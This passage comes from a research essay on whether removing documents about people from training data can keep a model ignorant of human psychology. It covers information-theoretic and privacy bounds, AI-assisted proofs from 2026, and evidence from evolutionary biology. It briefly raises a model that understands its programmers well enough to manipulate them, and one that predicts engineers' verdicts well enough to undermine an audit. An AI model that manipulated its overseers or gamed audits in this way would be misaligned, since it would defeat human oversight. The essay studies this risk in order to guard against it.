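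The rule for updating on evidence shows how the two readings differ. If *d* is the three frames, *G* is general relativity and *N* is Newton's theory, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid d)}{P(N\mid d)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(d\mid G)}{P(d\mid N)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the apple, and the last compares how likely the frames are under each theory. Over three frames, the theories' predictions differ by far less than the width of an atom, so a webcam would record the same thing either way and the last fraction is 1. The superintelligence would therefore give general relativity the same odds after seeing the apple as before.

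Those prior odds might not be negligible. The equations of general relativity are short, and a reasoner who knew curved geometry well might find them nearly as simple as Newton's. In that case the theory would be on the list because of its simplicity, and the apple would not be evidence for it over Newton's.

Only the weaker reading holds up. A strong reasoner could well consider the right theory very early, along with many rivals, but it wouldn't have grounds to believe that theory. This reading also fits Yudkowsky's wording better, since he wrote of "a hypothesis under direct consideration" and allowed that it might not be the leading one.

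The claim is still stronger than the monkey comparison suggests, because a reasoner with an organised list needs much less evidence later. In the story, 128 bits are enough to reject the leading automaton theories because scientists have spent ten years working out what each theory predicts. Something similar could happen with nodding. A model trained on the primate corpus might work out that people probably signal agreement by moving their heads, with nodding and shaking as the main candidates, but be unable to choose between them. If a user's prompt then mentioned that a customer had nodded and signed the form, that would more or less settle the question. A model that had never considered the matter might need many more examples.

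A developer could therefore measure real ignorance at the end of training and find that much of it disappears after a few conversations. The preparation helps much less with a large number of unrelated customs. If 1,000 yes-or-no customs are independent and both answers are equally likely for each, the model needs 1,000 bits of evidence to identify them all, however well prepared it is.

### Long proofs from short premises

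All this matters only if real models can reason far beyond what they are given. Researchers have begun to test this in science with models trained only on old texts, and in mathematics the evidence is now very strong. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems have been solved since September 2026.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the simplest case, a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, whose determinant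 is *ad* − *bc* and whose permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full.

The determinant can be computed with a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, because subtracting one row from another leaves it unchanged. Take a two-by-two matrix in which every entry is 1. Subtracting the first row from the second turns the second row into zeros. The determinant is 0 before and after, but the permanent drops from 2 to 0, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the permanent. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no efficient shortcut, because any method built from additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and three independently written programs accepted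 Anthropic's version.

Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, but it shows how short the premises of such a result can be. Apart from its own code, it depends directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

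The Riemann hypothesis had always followed from those axioms, but mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. Claude could not have learned the finished proof from a training document, because nobody had found one. Claude did have a great deal of learned human mathematics to reason from. This should not reassure a developer who wants a model for science and engineering, since that model's training data would contain the same mathematics.

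No one could have predicted from a perfect measure of mutual information that Claude would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is true in every possible world, so an ideal reasoner would never have been uncertain about it, and every dataset contained 0 bits of information about it both before and after the proof.

### Why proofs don't reveal customs

None of this helps a model find out whether people nod to say yes. A proof shows only what follows from its premises, and arithmetic is the same whether or not people nod to say yes.

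In physics, too, what follows from equations can differ from what is true of the world. An OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study how fluids move, occasionally give a fluid infinite speed, according to Scientific American. No real fluid can do that, so the theorem reveals a fault in the equations. Finding out what a real fluid does in those conditions requires measuring one. OpenAI's October 2026 proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, gave part of the theory a rigorous mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well.

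Theorems can still help a model learn contingent facts. Suppose a model proves that any species with feature A must also have feature B, and its data shows that humans have feature A. It can then conclude that humans have feature B, even if the proof was too long for any human to find and no document mentions B. The information about B was already in the data, but the model needed the theorem to extract it.

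Better reasoning therefore never lets a model know more about contingent facts than the upper bound set by its training data allows, though it can let the model know much more than a practical leakage score indicates. The training data places no upper bound on knowledge of theorems.

### An exclusion that is good enough

Yudkowsky ends his account of epistemic exclusion by conceding that an imperfect exclusion might serve whatever practical purpose someone has for it. The AI might not have to make the best possible predictions about everything else while knowing nothing at all about the excluded subject.

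In the freezer example, the developer could let the AI keep predicting 10.5 and accept an error of half a kilowatt-hour a day. The developer of the primate corpus could likewise accept slightly worse predictions of p-values. Ordinary training would tend to reduce these errors, so the developer would need some way to prevent that. Arbital allows for a similar compromise, in which the genie has a fairly sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions but not one good enough to manipulate them.

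A developer who wants to use this concession has to decide how much knowledge is too much. Suppose the purpose is to protect an audit, and engineers approve half of all designs. The developer might decide the model should predict their verdicts correctly at most 60% of the time. Limiting the data can guarantee this on its own only if the data contains at most about 0.03 bits of information about each verdict, by the two-value version of Fano's inequality.

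## The view that a bound holds only for a stated learner and stated background knowledge

The limit of 0.03 bits per verdict protects the audit even against a reader with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. A dataset could contain far more information than that and still be safe in practice if the model had no workable way to extract it. People who take the third position ask how much a learner of a stated type, with a stated computing budget and stated background knowledge, could find out about people from the data. This is easier to answer, but the answer no longer applies once the learner improves or gets information from another source.

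### An encrypted psychology textbook

Suppose someone encrypts a psychology textbook with RSA, a common encryption method, and adds it to a dataset together with the public key. The key includes the product of two secret primes, which in a toy version is 33. To encrypt a letter with the code 4, the sender cubes it to get 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets back 4 as the remainder. The 33 and the exponent 3 are public and the 7 is private, but anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the 7, because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are very hard to factor. Real software also adds random padding to the message, so nobody can identify it by encrypting every likely message and comparing the results.

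A reader with unlimited computing power could factor the number in the public key and read the whole book. The encrypted version, with its public key, therefore has the same mutual information with human psychology as the plain text, even though a reader with an ordinary computer would get nothing from it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that distinguishes these two readers. They start with a family of predictors, *V*, which contains every method of prediction that the reader could use. If *X* is the data and *Y* is the answer, the uncertainty that remains is the average code length under the best predictor in the family:

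$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the answer *y* after seeing the data *x*. Usable information is the amount by which the data reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y\mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y\mid X)$$

The symbol ∅ means that the reader sees no data. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

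Suppose the textbook answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about people and has no bearing on the other 100. The mutual information between the book and the answers is 900 bits, whether or not the book is encrypted. A limited reader who has only the encrypted book must guess every answer and needs 1,000 bits, the same as with no book, so the usable information is 0. With the plain text, the same reader needs only 100 bits for the remaining questions, so the usable information is 900 bits.

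Decryption has therefore created 900 bits of usable information without any new data. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which limits only mutual information. Xu and colleagues argue that much of machine learning works this way, since a network that turns pixels into useful features adds nothing to the image but makes it much easier to use for prediction. The AI proofs of 2026 did something similar for theorems.

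The quantity can also be applied to single examples, as in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% without a document and 80% with it, the document provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The figure is negative when the document lowers that probability. A developer could use it to find which papers in a corpus help a given model answer questions about people.

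Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of predictors is simple enough, an estimate from samples will probably be close to the true value. Suppose a developer has a million papers by authors of known age and wants to know how well a linear formula could predict age from the reported p-values. If the p-values and the age are each scaled to a length of at most 1, the theorem implies that the estimate is within about 0.055 bits of the true value, with 98% confidence. This bounds the usable information from above as well as below, which the usual estimators of mutual information can't do. However, the result covers only linear formulas, and it requires many independent pairs of papers and authors. A developer can't get a comparable sample for facts about humanity as a whole, because there is only one humanity and one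 corpus.

### Structure and noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from three standard ideas about information that seem to conflict with how machine learning works in practice.

AlphaZero is evidence against the claim that deterministic processing can't add information. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, and its networks have tens of millions of parameters, while the rules fit into a few hundred bytes. There is also evidence against the claim that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information it contains. A model that reads two primes followed by their product only has to multiply, whereas one that reads the product first has to factor it. Finzi and colleagues use an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever to dispute the claim that a model trained to predict data can at best imitate the process that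 produced it. A mystery writer can pick the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name when the text reveals it has to solve the case.

All of these paradoxes disappear if the observer has limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues consider every program that can calculate the probability of the data within *T* steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

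$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\ \Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The length of the chosen program, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that an observer with that budget can find. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random. A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to 0 and 1 for each bit. A repeating pattern of 0s and 1s has very little of either.

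One of their experiments uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. The experimenters ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models of various sizes to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated the information in 100 million tokens of such results.

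Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the pattern has only moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, so the data had little epiplexity and little entropy. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1. The models made no progress, and the data had the maximum entropy but no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways. The models kept improving during training, and the data had a lot of epiplexity and some entropy.

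Each of these rules takes a few lines to program, and every starting row was random. A developer who judged the data by the simplicity of its source would have expected similar results across the rules.

Finzi and colleagues make what they call a crude estimate of epiplexity from a model's code lengths during training, much as Donoway and colleagues estimate excess description length. The crude estimate is typically several times larger than the one from a more rigorous method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both epiplexity and excess description length count structure of every kind, so neither gives a leakage score without changes.

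### From a weak learner to a stronger one

If a large model can make every prediction that a small one can, the lowest uncertainty it can reach is no higher than the small model's. The small model's results therefore set a minimum for how well the large one could predict, but no maximum. With the encrypted textbook, a small model would score 0 bits, while a model able to factor the key could score 900.

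The score is the difference between a model family's uncertainty without the data and its uncertainty with the data. A larger family may also predict better without the data, so the score can fall as models improve. A developer worried about how much the model will know should look at the uncertainty that remains after the model has learned from the data.

Unencrypted data can also look like noise to a weak learner. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The best possible strategy seems to be to try every combination of values for the hidden cells, 32 in the case of five cells, and reject those that don't fit the output as it appears. The models reached the best possible predictions, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Forty hidden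 cells would have about a trillion combinations, and a developer who tested any affordable model would probably conclude that those cells couldn't be recovered.

A weak learner may not even rank datasets correctly. The same researchers formatted a large collection of online chess games with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder. At small computing budgets, the two versions had about the same epiplexity. At larger budgets, the version with the position first had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. A developer with only small models would have had no reason to prefer either version.

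A defender of small-model scores could reply that models often improve regularly enough to extrapolate from small ones to larger ones. Finzi and colleagues use published measurements of how language models improve with size and data to calculate that the epiplexity of text grows roughly as the 0.19th power of computing power, as long as the computing budget is small relative to the dataset. By that formula, a model trained with a million times more computing power would extract about 14 times as much structure. The developer could measure several small models, fit a curve and add a margin.

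That forecast would be sensible, but it is not guaranteed to hold. The researchers also trained models on rule 54 over 64 steps, and had some of them write out intermediate rows instead of predicting the last one directly. These models did worse below a certain budget but suddenly did better above it, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Epiplexity dropped sharply at the same point, since the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of moving shapes and collisions. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have missed this change. The drop should not be read as a loss of knowledge, because the model now predicted the rows better than before.

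The learner is also difficult to state precisely. If the developer defines it as any program that answers within a second, that includes a program with the textbook's private key written into it, which can decrypt a page almost instantly. Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, so the encrypted book would count as readable even if nobody could find that program without first factoring the key. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that the measure limits the time needed to use a predictor but not the time needed to find it. In their own measurements, one budget covers both training the model and running it. This makes the figures more realistic, but the figures then reflect only the training methods that the experimenters tried, and somebody may invent a better one.

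Cryptography is the main field with bounds that hold against every learner with limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string, for example 256 bits into a million. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the long string contains only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, the string has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure to learn for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Most cryptographers believe that these generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Cipher designers work hard to make this kind of assumption plausible. There is no similar reason to think that inferring human attachment from the stress hormones of infant monkeys is as hard as breaking a cipher, and it is almost certainly much easier.

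### What the learner already knows

Extra information can make data readable, just as more computing power can. For example, someone could give the learner the private key, which is about as long as the public one. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, describes a milder case. A program that simulates financial crises can teach a risk model a good deal, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to learn the patterns in them. If the model also receives the program's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse, because there is little left to learn.

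Background knowledge can also make harmless data revealing, a problem privacy researchers have studied for decades. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can meet this aim in general.

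They use height as an example. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone then learns that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little to a person without the database, but anyone who has it can look up the average, subtract two inches and know her height. This works even if her own record isn't in the database.

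The proof shows that a remark of this kind almost always exists. Suppose the database lets an analyst work out the four bits 1011, which nobody could have guessed beforehand, and the secret about some person is 0110. Someone who knows both can XOR them and tell the analyst the result, 1101. On its own, 1101 reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret is equally compatible with it. But the analyst can XOR it with 1011 to recover 0110.

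Real answers are partly predictable, so Dwork and Naor first condense them into a shorter string that is almost perfectly random. If the database adds noise to its answers, they use an error-correcting code so that the analyst can still recover the same string. The attack succeeds with probability close to 1 and needs little computing power, so the computational limits that protect the encrypted textbook don't help here. It fails only against useless databases, such as one that returns random numbers.

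Dwork and Naor concede that an adversary who receives exactly the right remark is "arguably contrived". It seems less contrived for an AI model, because its users all know a great deal about people and often explain one thing by comparing it with another. Suppose the primate corpus reports that a certain macaque spends 40 minutes a day grooming its companions, and a user later mentions that people in her office gossip for about twice as long as that macaque grooms. The model can then infer that they gossip for about 80 minutes a day. A leakage score on the corpus would correctly have counted the grooming figure as zero bits of information about office gossip, and a model that had never read about macaques could have learned little from the user's remark.

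In the notation used earlier, with *B* for background knowledge, the total information about a fact *W* is

$$I(W;D,B) = I(W;B) + I(W;D\mid B)$$

The last term is the information the dataset adds for a reader who already has the background knowledge. In the four-bit example, the database and the remark each provide 0 bits about the secret on their own, but the database provides 4 bits to a reader who already has the remark. A low value of I(*W*;*D*) therefore doesn't limit I(*W*;*D*|*B*).

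Lecture slides from Duke University (2012) present the general result as a "no free lunch" theorem. Nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary already knows. The same applies to a leakage score, so a developer has to list the background knowledge the score assumes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a definition that would fit such a list, because it measures what a given type of learner can get from one source beyond what it can get from another. The developer could test a model that already has a set of reference books, add the primate corpus, and measure how much better it predicts answers about people, but the result would hold only for that model with those books.

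The developer can list the background knowledge for a training run, but after release any user can add to it.

### Limiting what one document can change

Since Dalenius's aim was out of reach, privacy researchers adopted a weaker one. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proposed measuring the extra risk that people run by taking part in a database. A procedure *K*, which might calculate an average or train a model, is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible results,

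$$\Pr[K(D_1)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in S]$$

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of anything the procedure might produce. To satisfy the inequality, the procedure must be partly random. Suppose the database holds the heights of 1,000 Lithuanian women, all between 48 and 84 inches. One woman's record can shift the average by at most about 0.036 inches. If the database adds noise from a suitable distribution to the average, with a typical size of 0.36 inches, ε is 0.1. Nobody can tell much from the result about whether a particular woman took part, but anyone who heard the remark about Terry Gross can still work out Gross's height to within about a third of an inch.

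A developer might hope to use the same guarantee to limit what a model learns about people. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one document can change any probability by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.105. If the trained model had a 50% chance of concluding that people nod to say yes, the change would keep that chance between 45.2% and 54.8%.

For a group of documents, the factors multiply. A hundred documents allow a factor of *e*^10, or about 22,000, which could raise the 50% chance to 99.998%. The 2,000 papers in the primate corpus that mention human behaviour would allow a factor of *e*^200, a number with 87 digits, so the guarantee is empty for a whole subject area. Dwork and Naor intended this, since the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. They write that the protection should be expected to disintegrate as the group grows.

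A developer could choose a much smaller ε, so that even 2,000 documents together had little influence. But the developer would need to know which documents matter, and could then delete them instead, which removes their influence completely. If the information is spread over the other 998,000 papers, neither method removes it.

Differential privacy gives the developer an upper bound that is easy to calculate. If ε is 0.1, removing all one million papers, one at a time, changes any probability by a factor of at most *e*^100,000. The trained model therefore contains at most 100,000 nats, or about 144,000 bits, of information about the corpus, and no more than that about people. This is far below the limit of 120 billion bits set by the size of the data. However, 144,000 bits is only 18 kilobytes, slightly more than one compressed paper, and the limit covers physics and genetics as well as psychology.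 A model that had learned so little from its corpus would be no use for designing a catalyst.

Developers who want a useful model accept a weaker guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy. It guarantees an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a very small allowance for failure. This means one sequence can change the probability of any given training outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but generally knows one that appears in many. On standard tests, it performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

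Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages sampled from its training data, and it never reproduced the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) repeats the test with 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a larger model trained in a similar way without differential privacy. The experimenters couldn't check how often these passages occur in VaultGemma's own training data. If each occurs five times, in separate sequences, the permitted factor is *e*^10, or about 22,000, the same as for a hundred documents at ε = 0.1. Common facts about people occur far more than five times in ordinary text.

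### General facts about people

Even a perfect version of differential privacy would protect the wrong thing for this purpose. In a 2021 working paper, Kenny and colleagues examined the privacy system the US Census Bureau planned to use for the 2020 census. They predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, and the predictions were about as accurate with the protected census data as with the older data. They took this as a sign that the system might not protect privacy.

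Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system was working as intended. They compared the case with medical research. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and some were finished before he was born. They wrote that calling such a conclusion a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

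Most of human psychology consists of general facts like the one about smoking. For example, a great many people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and this fact doesn't depend on any one person's record. Differential privacy is designed to allow a model to learn such facts.

A leakage score must compare what a reader knows with the data to what the same reader would have known without it, which is the comparison Dalenius had in mind. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), on the 2020 census, rejects this comparison as a test of privacy because it would count general knowledge as a violation. For the developer of the primate corpus, though, the test should count general knowledge. It would do little harm if the model remembered that a certain keeper once lost his temper with a macaque, but the developer does not want it to know what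 makes people in general lose their tempers.

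## How much of human psychology follows from biology, evolution and physics

A model trained without documents about people could probably still infer from biology that people protect their children. The three views of leakage scores differ on how many facts about people can be inferred this way. If a little biology is enough to derive most of human psychology, a developer can't teach a model biology and also prevent it from working out most of psychology. Deleting documents about people would remove much more of what the model knows about psychology if most of psychology depends on customs, accidents and personal experience.

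### From costly brains to parental love

Suppose the developer has deleted the 2,000 papers that mention human behaviour from the primate corpus. A strong learner could still reason about human families in five steps, each of which depends on information in the remaining papers.

| Step | Conclusion | What the data has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human brain is expensive to grow and run | Its weight and its oxygen use |
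| 2 | Children grow slowly and can't feed themselves for years | Growth curves and the ages at which teeth appear |
| 3 | Somebody feeds and protects them | The fact that the species has survived |
| 4 | Close relatives, above all mothers, do most of this | Pregnancy, milk, the rules of inheritance, and rough costs and benefits |
| 5 | People love their children and favour their kin | How hormones and motives drive care in other mammals |

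The first three steps are fairly safe. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. A child's brain takes an even larger share, which probably slows the growth of the rest of the body. A species whose young stay helpless for years would die out if nobody looked after them.

The fourth step relies on a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, who worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours helping a relative. Suppose a gene makes its carriers share food. Sharing costs the giver *c* offspring and allows the recipient to have *b* more. The recipient has inherited the same gene with probability *r*, which biologists call relatedness. The gene therefore loses copies in proportion to *c* and gains them in proportion to *rb*, so it spreads if

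$$rb > c$$

Relatedness (*r*) is 1/2 between a parent and a child, 1/4 between an aunt and a nephew, and 1/8 between first cousins. Suppose that sharing food reduces the giver's number of future children by 0.2, on average, and increases the recipient's by 0.6 (*b*). When a mother feeds her child, *rb* is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 she loses, so selection favours sharing. When an aunt feeds her nephew, *rb* is only 0.15, so selection works against it. The nephew would have to gain more than 0.8 of a child for selection to favour her sharing with him.

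The rule holds for any species that inherits genes in this way, but the values of *b* and *c* have to come from data, and they can reverse the conclusion. If a newborn is so sickly that feeding it has a benefit of only 0.3, *rb* falls to 0.15 and the same mother does better, in evolutionary terms, by abandoning it. Fathers are harder to predict. A man with a 90% chance of being the real father has an expected relatedness of 0.45, so *rb* is 0.27, which favours care if *c* is 0.2. But *c* may be well above 0.2 if he could be fathering children elsewhere. In most mammal species, fathers provide very little care. The model would probably conclude that human mothers look after their children, but its prediction for fathers would be much less certain.

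The last step, from behaviour to psychology, is the weakest. Selection acts on what animals do, and many inner rules would lead them to feed mostly their own young. Many birds feed whatever chick is in the nest, which is why cuckoos can leave eggs with them. People might recognise their kin by smell, by growing up with them or from what others tell them, and each of these would predict different feelings towards adopted children.

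If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 59% likely to hold. Papers on other apes would raise that figure considerably, since ape mothers also carry and nurse their young for years.

### A mammal that nobody had observed

Predicting behaviour that nobody has seen is a better test than deriving parental love, because parental love is easy to derive when everyone already knows about it. Biology has at least one good example of such a prediction.

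In ants, bees and wasps, males have one set of chromosomes and females have two. Sisters share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother, so their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 between a female and her own offspring. Hamilton suggested that this was why sterile workers that raise their sisters evolved so many times in these insects. However, termites also have sterile workers, even though both sexes have two sets of chromosomes.

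In 1974 the zoologist Richard Alexander argued that parental care, and the opportunity it gives parents to manipulate their offspring, mattered more than this genetic peculiarity. Braude (1997) recounts in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* that critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young extensively, so some of them should have evolved eusociality, the system of a queen and sterile workers. Biologists knew of no eusocial vertebrate, and Alexander responded by working out what one would be like.

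Alexander started from primitive termites, which nest inside logs. The animal's nest would have to be safe, expandable and close to plentiful food that it could collect with little risk. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, which suggested a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because the grubs and small roots that moles eat are too scattered to feed a group. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but can be stopped by one or two defenders. Plants tend to grow large tubers where wet and dry seasons alternate, and only hard clay would keep digging predators out, so he placed the animal in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

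He presented this description in lectures at several American universities in 1975 and 1976. At one of them, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it perfectly described the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa. The biologist Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but its social system was unknown. Later observations in the field and the laboratory showed that it is eusocial.

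Braude wrote this account to answer creationists who said that evolutionary theory predicts nothing, and he presents Alexander's prediction as a clear success. It is slightly less impressive than he suggests. The twelve features he lists are not independent, since several of them lead to the next. Alexander also described what a eusocial mammal would be like without claiming that one existed, and many burrowing rodents have no workers. Even so, Alexander used a general theory and the behaviour of insects to describe a mammal whose social life nobody had studied. A strong learner with papers on macaques would be better placed to do the same for people, because people are much more closely related to macaques than mole-rats are to termites.

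The prediction was also coarse. Alexander's reasoning could not have settled whether mole-rat queens can succeed one another peacefully. Researchers later believed that succession happened only through aggression, until the Salk Institute's *Can naked mole rats peacefully hand over power?* (2026) reported that it can also happen peacefully.

### Forgetting and mental shortcuts

Some features of the mind may follow from the fact that thinking takes time and energy. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) makes this argument about forgetting. Because a memory system can't keep everything instantly available, it does best if it ranks memories by the probability *p* that it needs them now, and stops searching when the effort of considering another memory exceeds *p* times the gain from finding the right one. If success is worth 100 times the effort of considering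 one memory, the system should ignore every memory with *p* below 1%. Forgetting should therefore follow the same curve as the decline in the need for information over time.

Anderson and Schooler measured that decline in two years of New York Times headlines, recordings of people talking to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's email. In the headlines, the odds that a word would appear on a given day fell in proportion to *t*^−0.73, where *t* is the number of days since it last appeared. Each doubling of the gap cut the odds by about 40%. The other two sources gave similar curves, with exponents of −0.77 and −0.83.

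They compared these curves with experiments by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 measured how much effort he saved when he relearned lists of nonsense syllables. He saved about 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month, which is close to a curve of the same type. If memory lost a constant fraction in each unit of time, as many psychologists had expected, the first day's rate of loss would have left him with practically nothing after a month.

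Word patterns in the headlines also matched the way spacing affects memory. People who study something twice in quick succession remember it better soon afterwards, but people who leave a long gap between the two sessions remember it better much later. Similarly, a word that had appeared in the headlines twice close together was more likely to return soon, while a word whose two appearances were far apart was more likely to return after a long absence.

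This tells the model less about human memory than it might seem to. The theory predicts the shape of the forgetting curve but not its speed, since Ebbinghaus's exponent was only 0.126. A developer trying to exclude psychology would also delete headlines, parents' speech and email, because they are human communication. The model might instead use how often technical terms recur in the primate papers, or how often monkeys return to the same fruit tree.

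Limited effort can also produce biases. Suppose someone estimates a quantity whose true value is 20 by correcting a starting number in steps. Each step halves the remaining error, but takes enough effort that it is only worthwhile if it reduces the error by more than 6. From a starting point of 100, the error falls from 80 to 40, 20 and then 10. The next step would reduce it by only 5, so the person stops at an estimate of 30. From a starting point of 0, the same person stops at 10. Psychologists call this bias toward the starting number anchoring, and they found it in experiments long before anyone explained it by limited effort. The explanation also assumes that people estimate by correcting a starting number. A mind that used another method would make different mistakes, and we can't infer from the limits on effort which method human brains use.

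### A fly's behaviour from its wiring diagram

A model with a complete map of a brain might not need to guess the method. Researchers have such a map, called a connectome, for the fruit fly. It records which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, but it contains no statements about behaviour.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons into a simulation. They treated all the neurons as identical simple units, took almost every physical value from earlier work and left only one number to adjust. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% agreed with experiments, but some were easy to get right. In one set of tests, they switched on 106 types of neuron in live flies to see which ones made the fly extend part of its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.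 The model was right about 101 of them (95%), but always answering "no" would have been right about 92 (87%). Excluding this set, the model's accuracy was 84%.

Other results give the model stronger support. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although other researchers had linked them with attraction. When Shiu and colleagues activated those neurons in live flies, the flies did extend the proboscis less often.

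A second project combined wiring with an assumption about purpose. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the mapped connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, and set its 734 unknown physical values by training it to detect motion in videos (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). They used no recordings from living neurons. The trained models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and which cells detect the direction of movement. Models with random values still predicted the responses to light and darkness well, but were poor at predicting which cells detect direction. An evolutionary psychologist who combines anatomy with a guess about what a trait is for makes the same kind of inference, though with much less anatomy.

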